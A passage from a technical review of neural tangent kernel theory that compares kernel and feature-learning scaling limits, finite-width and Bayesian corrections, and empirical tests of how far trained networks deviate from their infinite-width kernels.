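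The linear network trained on one example (x = 1, target y) shows the difference exactly. Let Θ be the NTK multiplied by g², and let λ be its initial value. The same steps as for g = 1 show that $\Theta^2-4g^2F^2/n$ stays constant during training, so the final kernel is

$$\Theta(\infty)=\sqrt{\lambda^2+\frac{4g^2}{n}\big(y^2-F(0)^2\big)} .$$

Suppose λ = 2, F(0) = 0 and y = 1. In NTK scaling the kernel grows by 0.5% at n = 100 and by 0.005% at n = 10,000. In mean-field scaling with γ = 1 it grows by 41% at both widths.

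An expansion around the frozen kernel is then a series in γ²y², a quantity that widening the network does not reduce. The series converges only if γ|y| is at most 1. For γ = 1 and y = 3, the kernel grows by 4.3, but the first-order term is 9 and the second-order term is −20.

### Kernel limits and feature-learning limits

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified the possible scalings for networks of any fixed depth. They write the weights of layer l as $n^{-a_l}w^l$, start the trainable parameters $w^l$ with variance $n^{-2b_l}$, and use a learning rate proportional to $n^{-c}$. Training for a fixed number of steps then changes the activations in the last hidden layer by about $n^{-r}$, where

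$$r=\min\big(a_{L+1}+b_{L+1},\;2a_{L+1}+c\big)+c-1+\min_{l\le L}\big(2a_l+\mathbf 1[l=1]\big).$$

NTK scaling has $a_1=0$, every other $a_l=\tfrac12$, all $b_l=0$ and c = 0, which gives r = ½. To get r = 0, Yang and Hu propose maximal-update scaling, with $a_1=-\tfrac12$, $a_{L+1}=\tfrac12$, the other $a_l=0$, all $b_l=\tfrac12$ and c = 0. The main change from the usual initialization is that the output weights start with variance 1/n² instead of 1/n. With one hidden layer, maximal-update scaling is equivalent to mean-field scaling.

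Their theorem covers scalings in which the activations stay bounded as width grows and the output changes during training. The infinite-width network learns features if r = 0 and trains with a fixed kernel if r > 0, so no scaling in this class does both. The proof assumes tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU.

The theorem also implies that no infinite-width limit at fixed depth is a kernel theory with higher-order terms. In a feature-learning limit, the network's output is zero at initialization and the trained function is the same for every initialization, so the Bayesian interpretation of the Gaussian process limit does not apply.

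The value of r matters in practice for transfer learning, where one trains a network on a large task, then replaces its output layer and trains the new layer on the network's features. In a kernel limit, the similarities between features are the same as at random initialization, so the first stage of training has no effect on the second. Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limit for word embeddings and for image classification from a few examples. It outperformed both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as width increased.

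### A family of scalings between the two

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, connects NTK scaling and maximal-update scaling through a parameter s between 0 and 1. In the network with one hidden layer it corresponds to $g=n^{s/2}$. For deeper networks he derives the family from two requirements, that hidden preactivations stay of order one and that all layers contribute to the NTK at the same order. The kernel's movement is then of order

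$$\frac{L}{n^{1-s}} .$$

With eight hidden layers of width 100, this is 0.08 for s = 0, 0.8 for s = ½ and 8 for s = 1. The growth comes from the part of the kernel's change that is quadratic in the targets, as in the linear example. The part that depends on the initial output is still of order L/n.

For any s below 1, one can keep $L/n^{1-s}$ fixed while increasing both width and depth. Yang and Hu's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes fixed depth. With s = ½, n = 10,000 and L = 10, the kernel's movement is of order 0.1, while its relative variance between random initializations is of order L/n = 0.001. An intermediate s thus weakens the tradeoff between feature learning and random variation that Roberts and Yaida found at s = 0, and perturbation theory still applies if $L/n^{1-s}$ is small. Perturbation theory does not apply at s = 1, because no choice of width or depth makes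 the parameter small.

This is a scaling argument for smooth activations and includes no training experiments. Yaida gives an explicit demonstration only for one hidden layer that higher-order terms are suppressed, and he leaves open which s works best. He notes that an appendix of Yang and Hu's paper already contained an equivalent family.

### Finite-width corrections to a network that learns features

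In mean-field scaling, one can still expand in 1/n if the limit one expands around already includes feature learning. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) starts from dynamical mean-field theory. At infinite width, each neuron in a layer behaves as an independent draw from a single random process that unfolds during training. The kernels are averages over this process, which itself depends on the kernels, so one has to solve for both together.

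At finite width, the kernels and outputs vary between initializations. If the vector q collects their values at all training times, its probability density is proportional to $e^{nS(q)}$ for a function S that does not depend on n. S is stationary at the infinite-width solution $q_\infty$, and its second derivatives there give the size of the fluctuations:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q)\approx-\frac1n\big[\nabla^2S(q_\infty)\big]^{-1}.$$

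The strength γ enters S exactly, so only the width has to be large.

In the linear example with n = 100, the initial kernel has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. With γ = 1, the exact formula gives 5% after training on a target of 1 and 1% after training on a target of 3, because the final kernel depends more on the target and less on the initial weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same reduction in tanh networks with one hidden layer, where stronger feature learning also made predictions on a test input less variable. In a deep linear network, the kernel's relative variance again fell by the end of training, but the training error could vary more before then.

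These equations take a lot of computation to solve. For T time steps and P training examples, the matrix of second derivatives generally has about $T^4P^4$ entries, which is a trillion for 100 steps and 10 examples. Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the equations at a physicist's level of rigour and solved them only in simpler cases, such as one hidden layer or linear networks.

### When the training set is as large as the width

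In theorems about fixed data, the width n grows while the number of training examples P stays the same. If P grows too, many small random errors can add up to a large one. One example is a linear network with one hidden layer, NTK scaling and P uncorrelated inputs, with its initial output subtracted so that its output starts at zero. At infinite width, the training error stays parallel to the P-dimensional vector of targets and decays as $e^{-2t}$.

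At finite width the kernel has random entries of size $n^{-1/2}$ that link the target direction to the other P − 1 directions. Each of those directions therefore picks up an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. To leading order, their total squared error, relative to that in the target direction, is

$$\frac{t^2\,(P-1)}{n}.$$

At n = 100 and t = 1, this is 3% for four examples and 99% for a hundred. Bordelon and Pehlevan also derived this P/n growth in mean-field scaling. In their experiments, the leading approximation broke down as P approached the width. Stronger feature learning reduced the effect.

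Bayesian inference has a related problem, which the same kind of network shows in closed form. With the output weights V held fixed, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance ρK, where $\rho=|V|^2/n$. Before seeing data, ρ has a density proportional to $\rho^{n/2-1}e^{-n\rho/2}$, which concentrates at 1 as n grows. If the outputs must match the targets exactly, the likelihood of ρ is proportional to

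$$\rho^{-P/2}\,e^{-Pv/(2\rho)},\qquad v=\frac{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}{P},$$

where v measures the size of the targets relative to what the Gaussian process expects. The prior's exponent grows with n and the likelihood's with P. When α = P/n is fixed, neither dominates, and the most probable ρ solves

$$\rho^2-(1-\alpha)\,\rho-\alpha v=0 .$$

For small α, the solution is 1 + α(v − 1) to first order. The table compares this approximation with the full solution for v = 4, where the targets are about twice as large as expected.

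| P/n | ρ, first order | ρ, solution for large n and P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 31 | 3.3 |

As P/n increases further, ρ approaches v, so the data determine the scale of the kernel and the prior has little effect on it. The posterior variance is multiplied by the same factor ρ. Without observation noise, ρ cancels from the posterior mean, as with a Student's t process, and it has little effect on the mean if the noise is small compared with the eigenvalues of K. The small first-order corrections to the mean that Naveh and colleagues found for large training sets therefore do not show that the kernel stays close to its prior value.

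Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) call this approach kernel scaling in *Lecture notes*. In deep linear networks with P/n fixed, the kernel again acts as if only its overall scale had changed. In nonlinear networks, the kernel's shape may also have to change, so that inputs with similar targets become more alike. A second approach, kernel adaptation, allows for this. Both approaches replace the expansion with self-consistent equations like the one for ρ, in which the kernel and the trained outputs determine each other. The notes also derive the connection between the two.

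First-order theory can miss feature learning even when the expansion converges. Helias and colleagues cite a result that, in deep linear networks trained on targets from a teacher model, feature learning affects the error on new data only at second order and above.

The Bayesian equations describe only the end state of noisy gradient training, so Helias and colleagues exclude questions that depend on the path training takes, such as those about transfer learning or the order in which a network sees its examples.

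### Comparisons with trained networks

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports a large comparison on CIFAR-10 with 45,000 training images. The fully connected ReLU networks had three layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. In the basic setting, all were trained on squared error with a small learning rate and no weight decay. The table gives test accuracy in NTK scaling. An ensemble averages the outputs of 64 networks, and a linearized network keeps its own initial kernel throughout training.

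| Architecture | Single network | Ensemble | Linearized ensemble | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61% | 71% | 65% | 67% |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 81% | 85% | not reported | 77% |

The fully connected network is 12 points less accurate than its kernel, but averaging an ensemble of these networks removes the whole gap. Part of the gap would remain even at infinite width, because a single network's random initial output affects its predictions, while the kernel method uses the mean over initializations. Subtracting the initial output raised the finite network's accuracy from 46% to 52%. The rest of the gap is consistent with random variation in the kernel. Change in the kernel during training seems to add nothing, since the linearized ensemble does equally well.

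For convolutional networks without pooling, the ensemble is about six percentage points more accurate when the kernel changes during training than when it is frozen. This comparison tests Huang and Yau's explanation and supports it for this architecture. Linearized networks with pooling trained too slowly for a fair comparison.

Ordinary training methods widen the gap between a network and its kernel. With weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping, a single convolutional network without pooling reached 77% accuracy, ten points above its kernel. In some settings, its accuracy peaked at an intermediate width, which a single 1/n term cannot produce because it can only rise or fall steadily with width. Better image preprocessing raised the accuracy of the pooled network's kernel from 77% to 83%, so part of the pooled network's gap had little to do with width.

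Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked whether practical networks have the advantages that kernel theory promises. They ran three tests:

- **Fast optimization.** A theorem guarantees fast convergence of a second-order training method if the network's gradients change little within a certain distance of the starting point. A shallow ReLU network with 16 training examples failed this condition even at a width of ten million.
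- **Decisions under uncertainty.** An algorithm repeatedly chose actions and used kernel theory to decide how much to explore. It did little better than random choice, and increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference.
- **Forgetting.** Wider shallow networks forgot less of earlier tasks when they learned new ones. Wide residual networks trained to high accuracy did not forget less, and their weights kept moving substantially at every width tested.

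The first two tests are weak evidence about first-order corrections because their conditions and bounds are sufficient but may be far from necessary. In the shallow network, the relevant change in the gradients shrinks only as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it requires 64 times the width. The forgetting test is more informative because it measures movement directly. All three tests concern NTK theory, and Wenger and colleagues did not test maximal-update scaling.

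Bordelon and Pehlevan came closer to testing a first-order term in realistic training. They trained eight convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10, in mean-field scaling, and measured how fast the loss of their averaged outputs fell. This rate was linear in 1/n for wide networks, but fitting it below about 100 channels required a quadratic term. On a smaller subset of the images, the linear term was enough, as expected if more data makes higher orders more important. They fitted the 1/n coefficient to the measurements rather than predicting it.

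More recent work has improved the theory more than the tests. Guillen and colleagues cite both comparisons, along with a 2025 study by Liu and others, as evidence that finite networks deviate considerably from infinite-width kernels. They compute corrections but check them only on untrained networks, so the checks don't establish whether the corrections account for these deviations after training. A November 2026 review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still presents the NTK as a fixed kernel that gives exact training dynamics, which is true only in the kernel limit.

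### Is feature learning a small correction?

Roberts and Yaida argue that practical networks have a small but nonzero L/n, so the leading correction should capture most of what the infinite-width limit leaves out, including some feature learning. The networks in Lee and colleagues' experiments meet this condition, with L/n of 0.0015 for the fully connected ones and 0.016 for the convolutional ones. Yang and Hu's theorem is compatible with this view because it concerns infinite width, and they point out that finite networks with standard scaling do learn features.

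The opposing argument is that useful features change by much more than 1% or 2%. If pretraining changed the kernel by only that much, the change could hardly explain the gains from transfer learning. Lee and colleagues also found that, without pooling, wide convolutional networks were no more robust to shifted images than fully connected ones, even though weight sharing should help them recognize shifted objects. A narrower convolutional network with weight decay was much more robust, and they conjecture that weight sharing alone helps only far from the kernel regime.

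The ratio L/n alone does not determine the size of the correction, which also depends on the data. Lee and colleagues had 22 training images per neuron in a fully connected layer and 88 per channel in a convolutional one. Small kernel eigenvalues make the correction larger still. A six-point gain at L/n = 0.016 is therefore possible in NTK scaling, but this does not show that a first-order calculation would predict it. For fully connected networks trained with small steps, random variation explains the gap well. For convolutional networks and ordinary training methods, the size of the gaps and the peak at intermediate width suggest that higher-order terms matter.

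The table lists a suitable method for each combination of depth, data and scaling.

| Depth | Training examples | Output scaling | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/n small | Far fewer than n | NTK | First-order corrections around the frozen NTK |
| L comparable to n | Far fewer than n | NTK | Joint limit of depth and width, such as the log-normal law at initialization |
| $L/n^{1-s}$ small | Far fewer than n | Yaida's family, 0 < s < 1 | Expansion in $L/n^{1-s}$ |
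| L/n small | Far fewer than n | Mean-field or maximal-update | Dynamical mean-field theory with 1/n fluctuations |
| L/n small | Comparable to n or more | NTK | Bayesian kernel scaling or kernel adaptation |
| L/n small | Comparable to n or more | Maximal-update | Bayesian kernel adaptation |
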